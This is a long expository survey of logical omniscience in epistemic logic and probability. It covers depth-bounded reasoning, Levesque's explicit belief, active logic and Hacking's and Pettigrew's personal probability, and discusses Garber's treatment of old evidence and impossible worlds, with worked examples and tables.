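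At depth 0, a reasoner may draw a conclusion only when the truth table for a single "and", "or", "not" or "if ... then" leaves no alternative. The rules include these:

- From A, infer "A or B".
- From "A or B" and not-A, infer B.
- From "if A then B" and A, infer B.
- From "if A then B" and not-B, infer not-A.
- From not-(A and B) and A, infer not-B.

Suppose a guest is coming by train or by bus (p or q) and is not coming by train (not-p). The second rule immediately gives q, so the guest is coming by bus.

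Now suppose that the reasoner knows only three things: the guest is coming by train or by bus (p or q), the guest will be late if coming by train (if p then r), and the guest will be late if coming by bus (if q then r). Clearly the guest will be late, but none of the depth-0 rules applies. The rules for "or" require one of the alternatives to be known to be false, and the rules for "if ... then" require the truth value of p, q or r to be known. No single premise settles any of these, so r stays undetermined.

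In this example, "p or q" is true although p and q are both undetermined. If the reasoner had no information about how the guest was travelling, p, q and "p or q" would all be undetermined. The status of a compound statement therefore depends on more than the status of its parts. D'Agostino and colleagues prove that no ordinary truth table with finitely many values captures depth 0.

Depth 0 also has no tautologies. A reasoner with no information can leave every statement undetermined, even "p or not-p", without breaking a rule. This removes the requirement that everyone be certain of every logical truth, including the obvious ones that a reasoner could reasonably be expected to know.

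### Supposing a case and its opposite

Greater depths permit reasoning by cases. At depth 1 the reasoner may pick a statement, suppose first that it is true and then that it is false, and keep whatever follows at depth 0 in both cases. For example, the reasoner can show that the guest will be late (r) by considering whether the guest is coming by train. If so, the second premise gives r. If not, the first premise gives q, and the third then gives r. Since r follows either way, it holds at depth 1.

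In general, a conclusion A follows from some premises at depth k if there is a statement B such that A follows at depth k − 1 from the premises with B added, and also at depth k − 1 from the premises with not-B added. Depth therefore counts suppositions inside suppositions, and a derivation at depth k may have up to 2^k separate cases. (*Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (2023) uses the word "depth" for something else, the number of layers in statements such as "Anna knows that Ben knows that it is raining".)

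Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, holds at depth 1 because two cases, p true and p false, are enough to prove it, although its truth table has four rows. If p is true, the whole formula is true because its last part is true. If p is false, p → q is true, so (p → q) → p is false. The whole formula is then true because a conditional with a false first part is true.

People often overlook even a single supposition. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) uses a puzzle by Hector Levesque in which Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, and the question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. Over 80 per cent of experimental subjects get this wrong, and most of them say that nobody can tell. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she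 is not, married Jack is looking at her. Finding the answer requires reasoning at depth 1, since one has to suppose something about Anne.

With enough depth, the reasoner can derive every argument that is valid in classical propositional logic, and no level of the hierarchy includes an invalid one. Depth n is always enough for an argument with n simple statements, because supposing each of them in turn reproduces the rows of the truth table.

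Each fixed level of the hierarchy takes only polynomial time, which is its main attraction. If the premises and conclusion together contain n symbols, a program can check an inference at depth 0 in about n² steps. For each greater depth k, D'Agostino and colleagues define a weak and a strong version. The weak version, which is the one defined above, takes about n^(k+2) steps. The strong version takes about n^(2k+2) steps but lets the reasoner store an intermediate result and start again from it, which the weak version does not. The following table applies these bounds to a problem of 1,000 symbols on a computer that takes a billion steps a second, leaving out constant factors.

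| Depth | Weak version | Strong version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 1 | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| 3 | 12 days | 32 million years |

These are upper limits, and a good program would often finish much sooner. Gunnar Stålmarck independently developed a similar strategy, in which a program delays splitting into cases for as long as it can. Engineers have used his patented method to verify critical properties of industrial systems.

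So far the theory mostly covers propositional logic. *Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil) lays the foundations for extending it to "every" and "some", which most of mathematics needs.

### Contradictions and explicit belief

Limiting depth gives only partial protection against explosion. If a reasoner can derive both A and not-A at depth 0, every other statement also follows at depth 0, because the argument for explosion involves no suppositions. Contradictions that appear only beyond the reasoner's depth limit do not have this effect. For example, if a tax code contains a contradiction that first appears at depth 3, someone can safely draw conclusions from the code at depth 2 but would end up believing every statement if they reasoned to depth 3. The logic provides no rule for choosing which premise to give up at that point.

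Before devising the puzzle about Anne, Hector Levesque took a different approach in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). Jago reports Moshe Vardi's remark that even if idealised knowledge had a good defence, we would still want a logic of explicit knowledge. Levesque's paper supplies such a logic for belief. It treats a person's explicit beliefs as those they actually hold, and their implicit beliefs as everything that follows classically from the explicit ones. Implicit belief is still logically omniscient, so the interesting part is explicit belief.

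Levesque's semantics replaces complete, consistent scenarios with situations. A situation may support a statement's truth, its falsity, both or neither, which gives four values instead of two. It is like a folder of witness reports in which two witnesses may contradict each other about the colour of a car and nobody mentions the driver. An agent explicitly believes a statement if every situation the agent cannot rule out supports its truth.

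An agent can then believe both A and not-A without believing an unrelated statement B, because a situation may support A and not-A without supporting B. The agent also need not believe "B or not-B", since some situations support neither B nor not-B.

Stopping the contradiction from spreading also blocks some simple inferences. A situation can support both A and not-A but not B. It then supports "A or B" because it supports A. An agent who considers only this situation therefore believes "A or B" and not-A but does not believe B. So Levesque's agent cannot always conclude that the guest is coming by bus, which the depth-bounded reasoner does without any suppositions. But neither system is simply a weaker version of the other, because Levesque's agent sees immediately that "p and (q or r)" implies "(p and q) or (p and r)", while the depth-bounded reasoner has to reach depth 1 by supposing q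 and then not-q.

Levesque's agent is also less limited than it looks, because its explicit beliefs include everything that follows from any one of them in a logic called first-degree entailment, or FDE, however hard the derivation is. If the premises and the conclusion are already lists of clauses such as "p or not-q or r", checking that the conclusion follows is quick, because each of its clauses must include all the alternatives of some clause in the premises. But for formulas of arbitrary form, FDE is coNP-complete, just like classical propositional logic. D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas note this in *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE and its satellites* and add that the same is true of two related three-valued logics, LP, which drops FDE's value "neither", and K3, which drops "both". Since tolerating contradictions does not by itself make deduction easy, they give these logics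 depth-bounded hierarchies of their own.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) first extends Levesque's logic to several agents who have beliefs about each other's beliefs. It then adds an awareness condition, so that nobody has beliefs about a concept they have never considered. A third logic divides a person's mind into clusters of beliefs that may contradict one another. Someone can believe A in one frame of mind and not-A in another without ever combining the two. Each cluster is closed under classical consequence, so inferring B from "A or B" and not-A still works within a cluster, but the problem of limited time remains there.

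### Inference that takes time

All the logics so far describe a reasoner's beliefs after the permitted inferences are finished. Active logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed in the late 1980s under the name "step logic", describes the reasoning as it happens. Time moves forward in steps, and applying a rule takes one step. If the reasoner believes p and "if p then q" at step 5, it believes q at step 6. If it also believes "if q then r", it believes r at step 7. The reasoner also updates its belief about the current time at every step.

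Active logic accounts for the length of a chain of reasoning. A chain of a million conditionals involves no suppositions, so a depth-bounded reasoner has all its consequences at depth 0. In active logic, the reasoner takes a million ticks to reach the last one. Because the current time is one of the reasoner's beliefs, a planner who must act by step 100 can notice at step 60 that planning has used most of the available time. The reasoner can also check whether a statement is among its beliefs and, if not, record that it did not know the statement at that step.

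When A and not-A both appear among its beliefs, an active reasoner records the contradiction at the next tick and carries neither statement forward. It can later try to work out which one to restore. Levesque's agent keeps believing both. Dropping both statements may not remove the problem, because conclusions already drawn from A may remain, and the premises that produced A may produce it again. An active reasoner also cannot use an unrestricted rule that infers "A or B" from A, since that would add infinitely many beliefs in one tick.

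In the basic version of active logic, however, the reasoner applies every rule to all its current beliefs at each tick, so a late tick can take far more computation than an early one. To model a real deadline, someone using active logic would have to limit the number of inferences per tick and choose which ones to make first.

Ho Ngoc Duc also tried to represent reasoning effort in the logical language. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, describe two versions. In the first, someone who knows A and "if A then B" does not automatically know B but can come to know it after some effort. The second has a series of knowledge operators: one for what the agent knows now, one for what it can learn in a single reasoning step, one for two steps, and so on. Artemov and Kuznets approve of the idea but consider the project unfinished. They also observe that knowledge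 "within n steps" depends on choosing the right steps. An agent who follows a bad strategy, or does not think, will know no more after n steps than before.

### A test for omniscience

Artemov and Kuznets object more generally to earlier remedies, most of which add a filter to Hintikka's account of knowledge. Depending on the filter, an agent knows a fact only if it is on a list, the agent is aware of it, or one of the agent's algorithms can compute it. A strict filter leaves agents unable to make simple inferences. Relaxing it enough to allow those inferences tends to bring omniscience back, because any long proof consists of simple inferences. They compare noughts and crosses with chess. Both are finite games with fixed rules, so an omniscient player would never lose at noughts and crosses and would play chess perfectly. Adults can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, but nobody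 knows how to play perfect chess. A filter that only lets facts through or blocks them does not explain why chess is so much harder.

In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009), Artemov and Kuznets presented a quantitative test instead. Suppose a formal system E describes an agent's knowledge. The agent is free of logical omniscience if, for every valid statement in E that the agent knows some F, a program can find a proof of F in E in time polynomial in the length of that statement. So any claim to know F has to be long enough for a proof of F to be found within that time.

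The standard logics of knowledge fail the test because in them the agent knows every tautology F, and the statement "the agent knows F" is only slightly longer than F. Passing would require a polynomial-time method for finding a proof of every tautology, which can exist only if P = NP.

Artëmov and Kuznets show that justification logics pass the logical omniscience test. These logics replace "the agent knows F" with "t is a justification for F", where t is an expression that records how the agent can establish F. If F has a very long derivation, t must be very long too, so a program that reads all of "t is a justification for F" has time to reconstruct the proof.

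The test is useful for detecting logics that credit an agent with conclusions without counting the work of deriving them. It is less useful for describing what a limited reasoner knows, because it sets no upper limit on the size of t. An agent in a justification logic can have a justification with more symbols than anyone could read in a lifetime. The test also uses polynomial time as its standard, which is generous. Depth-bounded logic should pass at depth 50 as well as at depth 1, since a search at any fixed depth takes polynomial time.

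*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) continues the use of filters, restating omniscience as a problem about ignorance and filtering by subject matter. It adapts Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who knew that England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war, and it either can or cannot avoid nuclear war", yet William was ignorant only of the second. In the paper's semantics, an agent is ignorant whether a statement is true if they do not grasp its topic, or if they grasp it but can rule out neither the statement's truth nor its falsity.

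This explains William's ignorance well, but it explains much less well the ignorance of the student who is halfway through the truth table for Peirce's law. In this system, the topic of a compound statement is just the topics of its parts combined, so anyone who grasps p and q grasps every formula built from them. Since all the scenarios obey classical logic, such a person is never ignorant of a tautology about p and q, however long it is.

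### Degrees of belief at a limited depth

Depth-bounded logic sorts statements into three groups, which is too coarse for a person who has to bet on a statement. Baldi and Hosni add numerical degrees of belief to the logic. Their reasoner first divides a total weight of 1 among the pieces of information for which the evidence directly provides probabilities. At each further depth, the reasoner may split a piece of information into a case and its opposite and divide its weight between the two.

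The degree of belief in a statement at depth k is the total weight of the pieces that imply it at depth 0, leaving out any piece that is contradictory at that depth. The statement's plausibility is the total weight of the pieces that do not imply its negation at depth 0. The difference between plausibility and belief represents what the reasoner has not yet settled.

Baldi and Hosni apply this to an urn that Daniel Ellsberg used to argue against representing all uncertainty by exact probabilities. The reasoner knows that one third of the balls are red, that the rest are yellow or green in an unknown proportion, and that each ball has exactly one colour. At depth 0, "red" has weight 1/3 and "yellow or green" has weight 2/3. At depth 1, the reasoner splits "yellow or green" into the case where the ball is yellow and the case where it is not. The plausibilities in the table follow from Baldi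 and Hosni's definitions, assuming that the reasoner divides the weight equally between these two cases.

| Statement | Belief, depth 0 | Plausibility, depth 0 | Belief and plausibility, depth 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Green | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow or green | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

At depth 0, the reasoner has belief 2/3 in "yellow or green" but belief 0 in each colour separately. The separate beliefs do not sum to 2/3, so beliefs at this depth are not probabilities. This is deliberate, because it keeps a known proportion distinct from a guess made with no information.

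The plausibility of 1 for red has a different cause. It should be 1/3, because a ball that is yellow or green is not red. But deducing this requires considering the two colours separately, which a reasoner at depth 0 cannot do. The gap between belief and plausibility therefore comes partly from the unknown contents of the urn and partly from the reasoner's failure to complete a trivial deduction, and the two numbers do not show how much comes from each.

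Baldi and Hosni prove that, for any probability function over n simple statements, some way of splitting the weight matches it exactly by depth n. Conversely, if the splits eventually settle every statement and no case contains a hidden contradiction, the beliefs converge to a probability function as depth increases. Beliefs are also partly coherent at limited depth. If B follows from A at depth k and the reasoner chooses suitable splits, belief in B at depth k + 1 is at least as high as belief in A.

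Baldi and Hosni also consider a reasoner who has to satisfy a list of numerical constraints on several statements. Deciding whether an ordinary probability function could satisfy such a list is NP-complete. The corresponding problem for their belief and plausibility functions takes polynomial time at a fixed depth k, with some restrictions on the splits. However, the algorithm may have to examine up to s^(2^k − 1) ways of splitting, where s is the number of statements and parts of statements in the problem, so the exponent roughly doubles with each extra level of depth. For s = 100, that is a million ways at depth 2, 10^14 at depth 3 and 10^62 at depth 5. Baldi and Hosni acknowledge that this is essentially brute force and leave better algorithms to later work.

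### Choosing the depth

One can object that any choice of depth is arbitrary. Baldi and Hosni leave to future work the question of which depth is adequate for a given application. We cannot infer a natural depth from human reasoning either, since most people miss the single supposition in the puzzle about Anne, but nearly everyone follows it once they see it.

A deadline partly answers the question of which depth to choose. Someone with a problem of 1,000 symbols and an hour to spare could consult the table of running times and choose depth 2 in the weak version or depth 1 in the strong one. The available time then sets the depth, as a chess program's clock limits how many moves ahead it searches, so the choice is not arbitrary.

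The assumption that depth measures difficulty is harder to defend. A proof's depth depends on which statements the reasoner may suppose and which intermediate conclusions they may write down, and D'Agostino and colleagues leave both choices to the designer of the system. When they remove all the restrictions, depth 1 of the strong version includes the whole of classical propositional logic. The reasoner can prove any standard axiom by supposing first that it is true, which leaves nothing to prove, and then that it is false, which leads to a contradiction at depth 0. Every other tautology follows from the axioms by repeated modus ponens, and the reasoner can store each result on the way. A proof with a billion lines is therefore no deeper than a proof with one. The hierarchy works only because the restrictions prevent this. D'Agostino and colleagues also give a case in which allowing one extra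 intermediate statement, "A or B", reduces the depth that a proof needs.

Even with the restrictions, depth can understate or overstate the difficulty of a deduction. A list of premises that describes every step in the computation of a remote digit of π implies the digit at depth 0, since each step determines the next. A longer computation lengthens the premises but does not increase the depth. Conversely, the pigeonhole principle is obvious, but if the reasoner may suppose only simple statements, no fixed depth is enough to prove it for every number of holes. A proof at a fixed depth would translate into a resolution proof of polynomial length, which Haken's theorem rules out.

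The cutoff is therefore defensible as a budget for one search method, but much less convincing as a general limit on what a reasonable person should have noticed.

### Statements left undetermined

A second objection, which matters more to someone who has to act before the deduction is finished, is that these logics don't represent how likely an undecided statement is. Take a 200-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and let φ be the statement that the smaller prime ends in 7. The number determines whether φ is true, but nobody knows an efficient way to find out. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so a sensible person who has not factored the number would give φ a probability of about 1/4 and its negation about 3/4. Depth-bounded logic leaves both φ and not-φ undetermined until the search reaches the necessary depth. In Levesque's logic and active logic,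 the agent likewise does not believe either of them yet.

Baldi and Hosni's numbers improve on this when the evidence itself contains probabilities, as it does with the urn. A reasoner who has not split on φ has belief 0 and plausibility 1 for both φ and not-φ. The reasoner could split on φ and put 1/4 of the weight on one side, but the logic gives no reason to prefer 1/4 to 99/100, a gap it shares with I. J. Good's weakened axiom. Even in the urn example, Baldi and Hosni justify the equal division by the symmetry between yellow and green and say that other divisions are possible.

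Using the split here also conflicts with Baldi and Hosni's assumption that no case contains a "deep contradiction", meaning one that exists classically but is not visible at depth 0. If a contradiction appeared at a greater depth, the reasoner would have to remove the weight from that case and redistribute it. They leave this out because it would complicate the definitions without much conceptual gain. The algorithm behind their polynomial-time result looks only for contradictions visible at depth 0, and a complete check would amount to solving SAT. For empirical questions such as the colour of a ball, the assumption is usually harmless, since both cases are possible. For the prime factor it always fails, because either φ or not-φ is inconsistent with the 200-digit number, and the reasoner does not know which.

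## Probability over what has not been ruled out

Someone who has not factored the 200-digit number can sensibly spread probability over all four possible last digits of its smaller prime factor, even though three of them are impossible. Ian Hacking showed in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that this takes only a small change to the probability axioms, which is to replace "logically possible" with "personally possible". A statement is personally possible for anyone who does not know that it is false, even if it contains a contradiction that nobody has found. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, gives the two revised axioms in roughly this form:

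- If not-A is not personally possible, P(A) = 1.
- If "A and B" is not personally possible, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The axiom that no probability is negative stays the same.

Hacking adopted what he called the examiner's view of knowledge, on which someone can know p, know "if p then q" and understand modus ponens, yet not know q because they have never put the two together. An examiner who asks for q gives no marks for premises from which the candidate could have derived it. If knowledge were instead closed under known implication, people would know everything they could deduce step by step from what they already knew, which would bring back logical omniscience. Hacking also assigned probabilities to sentences instead of propositions. On a common definition, logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition, so if probabilities were assigned to propositions, nobody could be surer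 of one such sentence than of another.

### Betting and accuracy with a longer list of cases

The person with the envelope had credence 0.6 in A (the number is a prime greater than 3) and 0.3 in B (its square minus 1 is divisible by 24). For someone who has not proved that A implies B, it is personally possible that A is true and B is false, so the bets are no longer certain to lose.

According to Hacking's version of the Dutch book theorem, if your credences obey the revised axioms, a bookmaker who knows no more than you do cannot know that they will win money from you. A bookmaker who has proved that A implies B still can, like one who has seen the coin land. The theorem does not protect someone who has also proved it but keeps the old credences of 0.6 in A and 0.7 in not-B. This person knows that A and not-B exclude each other, so the second axiom would put their credence in "A or not-B"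 at 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. A friend with the same knowledge could sell them bets on both and be sure of a profit.

Pettigrew rebuilt Hacking's theory around worlds. A world here is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every statement the person has an opinion about, and it is personally possible until the person's observation, reasoning or other thinking has ruled it out. Pettigrew uses these worlds in the betting argument, concluding that a choice is irrational if another choice is better in every personally possible world. Judging choices by the actual world alone would make every losing bet irrational. Judging them by every world that could really have happened would still be too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so Carmichael could not have been anyone's protégé without Ture being so too, but a person who has never learned this can reasonably bet as if they were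 two people.

The resulting norm, Personal Probabilism, requires a person's credences to match some assignment of weights to the personally possible worlds. The weights must add up to 1, and the credence in each statement must equal the total weight of the worlds where it is true. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, these are exactly the credences that avoid a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair by the person's credences but together lose money in every personally possible world.

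A parallel theorem applies to the accuracy argument. One common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The table compares credences of 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B with credences of 0.45 in each.

| A | B | Inaccuracy of 0.6 and 0.3 | Inaccuracy of 0.45 and 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
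| True | True | 0.650 | 0.605 |
| False | True | 0.850 | 0.505 |
| False | False | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| True | False | 0.250 | 0.505 |

If only the first three rows count, the alternative is certain to be more accurate, and the original credences are defective. In the fourth row, however, the original credences are more accurate. Until that row is ruled out, no alternative is more accurate than the original credences in every case.

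### Learning by elimination

On Pettigrew's account, learning a logical fact has the same effect as learning an empirical one, because both rule out worlds. Suppose someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B" but the person has not yet noticed this. There are eight ways to assign "true" and "false" to three sentences, so eight worlds are open and any credences are permissible. Noticing that C means "A or B" rules out four of the worlds. The credence in C must then be at least as high as the credence in either A or B, and no higher than their sum. If the person later finds that A and B exclude each other, this rules out one more world, and the credence in C must equal the sum. The ordinary axioms therefore constrain the person's credences only as the person discovers the logical relations they describe.

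The person also needs a rule for changing the credences. Suppose they know what C means and have credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. These credences fix the weights of the four remaining worlds.

| World | Weight | Weight after ruling out "A and B" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Both false | 3/12 | 3/10 |

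After learning that A and B are not both true, the person removes the first world and scales up the weights of the rest. The new credences are 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C. Pettigrew proves that anyone who plans to update in some other way is open to a Dutch book with bets placed before and after the finding. The theorem assumes that the possible findings divide the worlds into groups that do not overlap. Here the three credences determine the weights, but with all eight worlds open, many sets of weights fit the same credences and can lead to different updates.

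### Peirce's law, row by row

The student working through the truth table for Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a good test of this account. The student does not know which of the four rows gives the actual truth values of p and q, and does not yet know whether the formula is true. Combining the four rows with the two possible values of the formula gives eight worlds. Suppose the student starts with weight 1/8 on each.

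The formula is true in four of the eight worlds, so the student's credence in it is 1/2. Working out the first row shows that the formula is true there, which eliminates the world where that row is actual and the formula is false. Four of the seven remaining worlds make the formula true, so the credence rises to 4/7. Working out the other three rows raises it to 4/6, 4/5 and then 1.

The credence in the formula rises at each step, as it should, but the credences in the rows of the truth table also change. Let p be "it is raining" and q "the bus is late", and let the first row be the one where both are true. The student's credence in that row starts at 1/4 and falls to 1/7 after the first calculation, because only one of the seven remaining worlds belongs to it. If the student works out the two rows with rain first, the credence that it is raining drops from 1/2 to 1/3 halfway through the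 exercise, even though filling in a truth table is no reason to change one's mind about the weather.

The student can avoid this by keeping each row's weight at 1/4. When a calculation rules out the false case in a row, that case's weight moves to the true case in the same row.

| Rows worked out | Credence in the formula, striking out worlds | Credence in each finished row | Credence in each unfinished row | Credence in the formula, row weights fixed |
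| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | – | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 5/8 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | – | 1 |

The last column follows from ordinary elimination over a fuller list of worlds, with no special rule for logical learning. By working out the first row, the student learns the formula's value there, whether or not that row is actual. The eight worlds cannot represent this information, because each gives the formula's value only in the actual row. A fuller world would specify which row is actual and the formula's value in all four rows. There are 4 × 16 = 64 such worlds. Finding that the formula is true in the first row eliminates 32 of them, eight for each row that might be actual, so the student's opinion about the weather does not change. The formula is true in 20 of the remaining 32 worlds, which gives it a probability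 of 5/8, and the later steps give 3/4, 7/8 and 1.

The smaller model also does not meet the condition of Pettigrew's theorem. Finding the formula false in the first row would have eliminated a different world, so six worlds remain under either finding. The theorem therefore does not support the sequence that starts with 4/7.

Even the better sequence depends on the equal weights. They make the four results independent, like coin tosses, so the credence that the formula is true in *every* row starts at 1/16 and has reached only 1/2 when one row is left. A student who has noticed that named formulas tend to be tautologies would start higher and rise faster. Personal Probabilism permits this student's credences and the equal weights, as well as the credences of a student who thinks for no reason that the last row will come out false.

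### Garber and the orbit of Mercury

By the middle of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the difference, and this counted as strong support for the theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that the usual account of evidence cannot explain this support. On that account, evidence E supports a theory T if P(T | E), the credence in T given E, is higher than P(T). But P(T | E) is P(T and E) divided by P(E), which equals P(T) for someone already certain of E, so facts that everyone knows could never support a new theory.

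Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), traced this problem of old evidence to logical omniscience. An omniscient physicist would have seen all the consequences of the equations on writing them down, and would have taken Mercury into account at once, whereas Einstein had to do a calculation. On this view, his confidence rose because he discovered that T implies E, and a theory of evidence has to account for such discoveries.

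Under I. J. Good's approach, the physicist responds to the discovery by setting P(E | T) to 1 and then restoring coherence. This does not help here, because P(E | T) is already 1 for someone who is certain of E. Garber notes that even when E is uncertain, the physicist can restore coherence in several ways, and P(T) may go up, go down or stay the same.

Garber added "T implies E" to the list of basic statements. A physicist with a particular problem needs probabilities only for a short list of hypotheses and observations, and the probability calculus treats each one as a simple letter, whatever its internal structure. If "T implies E" is also a simple letter, the axioms allow it any credence between 0 and 1. To make the letter behave like an implication, Garber required that anyone certain of both T and "T implies E" also be certain of E. He proved that this condition still allows intermediate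 credences in nearly all implications.

Here is his numerical example for someone who is already certain of E.

| | T implies E | T does not imply E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The credence in T starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Discovering the implication leaves only the first column, and the credence rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Pettigrew explains that recording the discovery by ruling out the world where T is true and E is false would achieve nothing, because a person who is certain of E already gives that world no weight. An implication also covers cases other than the actual one, as the results in the truth table did, so the description of a world has to include it as a separate item.

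Eells accepted the general strategy but objected that Garber's theory demands both too much and too little. It still requires certainty about every tautology built from the letters on the list, however large its truth table. Yet it lets a rational person doubt that "everything that is a fish is a fish", because the structure of that sentence involves "every" and the theory therefore treats it as a simple letter. Moving to a richer logic would not help, since any boundary would still require certainty about some hard truths and allow doubt about some easy ones. Eells suggested drawing the line by the complexity of the logical fact, but did not try to define a measure of complexity.

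Eells also objected that the numbers in the table show only that discovering an implication can raise confidence in a theory, not that it should. Garber noted that it does so exactly when the implication seems more likely if T is true than if T is false. Richard Jeffrey tried to do better by finding general conditions under which confidence must rise. One was that learning just that T makes some prediction about Mercury, right or wrong, should not lower one's confidence in T. Eells replied with the example of a physicist who has credence 0.6 in T and thinks it equally likely that T implies E and that it implies not-E. Since E is certain, T must be false if it implies not-E. Learning that T implies one or the other therefore lowers the physicist's credence in T from 0.6 to at most 1/2. This violates Jeffrey's condition, even though a successful prediction would impress this physicist more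 than it would most others.

Discovering that a theory implies a known fact can also count against the theory. Jeffrey imagined a theory of acupuncture that turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the slight reddening of light as it moves away from a massive body. The most likely explanation would be that the theory is inconsistent and therefore implies everything. Eells concluded that no general formula would separate the implications that support a theory from those that count against it. This seems right, because the difference depends on what the theory and the evidence are about.

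Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, revived the approach in 2015 with versions in which the theory has to explain the evidence but need not imply it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), goes further and argues that no solution of this type can work, and that classical Bayesian theory has a straightforward answer. The dispute is mainly about what it means for evidence to support a theory, and its outcome does not affect Garber's proof that a person can be uncertain about implications without breaking the axioms of a limited language.

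### Impossible worlds and impossible premises

A personally possible world can be one where the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. Hintikka's scenarios with hidden contradictions were impossible worlds of this kind. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring apply the idea to credences and consider two views about what an impossible world can be like.

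On one view, impossible worlds may break the laws of classical logic but must obey those of some weaker logic. A person would then have to be certain of every truth of the weaker logic, however complicated, and so would still be omniscient about that logic. On the other view, impossible worlds obey no logical laws. That removes omniscience entirely, but it also allows someone to be sure of "A and B" while doubting A. A compromise in which worlds obey only easy, one-step inferences fails, because a world that obeys every step also obeys every chain of steps.

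Philosophers also disagree about whether impossible worlds exist and what they are made of. Pettigrew's theory does not depend on the answers, since a list of sentences, each marked "true" or "false", is enough for it.

Impossible worlds are also useful for answering questions whose premise is impossible. Suppose a program prints the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who does not know the digit can easily answer "if the digit is a 7, will the program print an odd number?" by looking only at the open worlds where the digit is a 7. But if they then calculate the digit and find that it is not a 7, those worlds have no weight, and calculating a credence given that the digit is a 7 would require dividing by zero.

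There still seems to be a sensible answer to what the program *would* have printed if the digit had been a 7. In the best-known theory of such conditionals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a conditional is true if, among the possible worlds where its premise holds, its conclusion also holds in those most like the actual world. If the premise is impossible, there are no such worlds, and on Lewis's version every conclusion then counts as correct. Daniel Nolan gave a counterexample in 1997. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compasses. If he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, but on Lewis's theory it is equally true that they would have cared a great deal.

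Nolan's remedy was to consider impossible worlds as well. This gives the right result about the children, but it requires judging which impossible worlds are most like ours. If the 87,653rd digit of π had been a 7, perhaps π would have been a slightly different number, or perhaps the rules for calculating it would have worked differently for that one digit. Nobody has found a general rule for choosing, and the right choice also varies with the purpose. A mathematician who supposes, for the sake of a proof, that there is a largest prime follows the absurd consequences until they produce a contradiction, whereas in Nolan's example the consequences must not reach the children. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, therefore keep Lewis's rule and regard the intuition about the children as a mistake.

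### How much the revised axioms require

Hacking's theory may be too permissive. Eells observed that if you are unaware of an inconsistency in your credences, then so is any opponent who knows no more than you, and Hacking's test cannot detect it. You therefore count as rational as long as you do not *know* that you are incoherent. Skipper and Bjerring add that Hacking set no limit on how obvious an inconsistency a rational person may overlook.

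In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci goes further and argues that a theory of this sort can require nothing at all. He targets Robbie Williams's version, in which the open possibilities are whatever the person thinks might be true. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a credence of 1/2, snow 1/2, and "rain or snow" only 3/4. This looks like a mistake if rain and snow exclude each other, but we can always say that the person thinks both might happen. If every apparent mistake can be explained this way, no credences can violate the theory's rules.

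Pettigrew thinks that Personal Probabilism escapes the charge because each person has to be certain of some logical truths, even if there may be none that everyone has to be certain of. Pettigrew has taught logic for years and often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not-q then not-p", so he has ruled out every world where this fails. If a lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in that implication, he would be breaking the norm. The reply works as long as we can tell which worlds a person has ruled out without looking at their credences. Pettigrew mostly leaves open how reasoning rules out worlds, so his defence is incomplete.

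Dogramaci prefers Hacking's approach to Williams's, but amends it in two ways. First, the requirements depend on what you are *in a position* to know, so nobody can escape them by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. Second, they apply only to statements that you have considered or ought to have considered, so nobody has to fill their mind with trivia. Kelly must therefore conclude that the bear cub puts her in danger, but nobody has to be certain of Fermat's last theorem without seeing a proof.

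These amendments deal with many cases of laziness, but they rely heavily on the phrase "in a position to know", which Dogramaci does not analyze. They also inherit an awkward feature of Hacking's axioms, which require a credence of 1 in everything a person knows, including facts about the world, so a man who knows where he parked his car would have to bet his house on its location to win a dollar.

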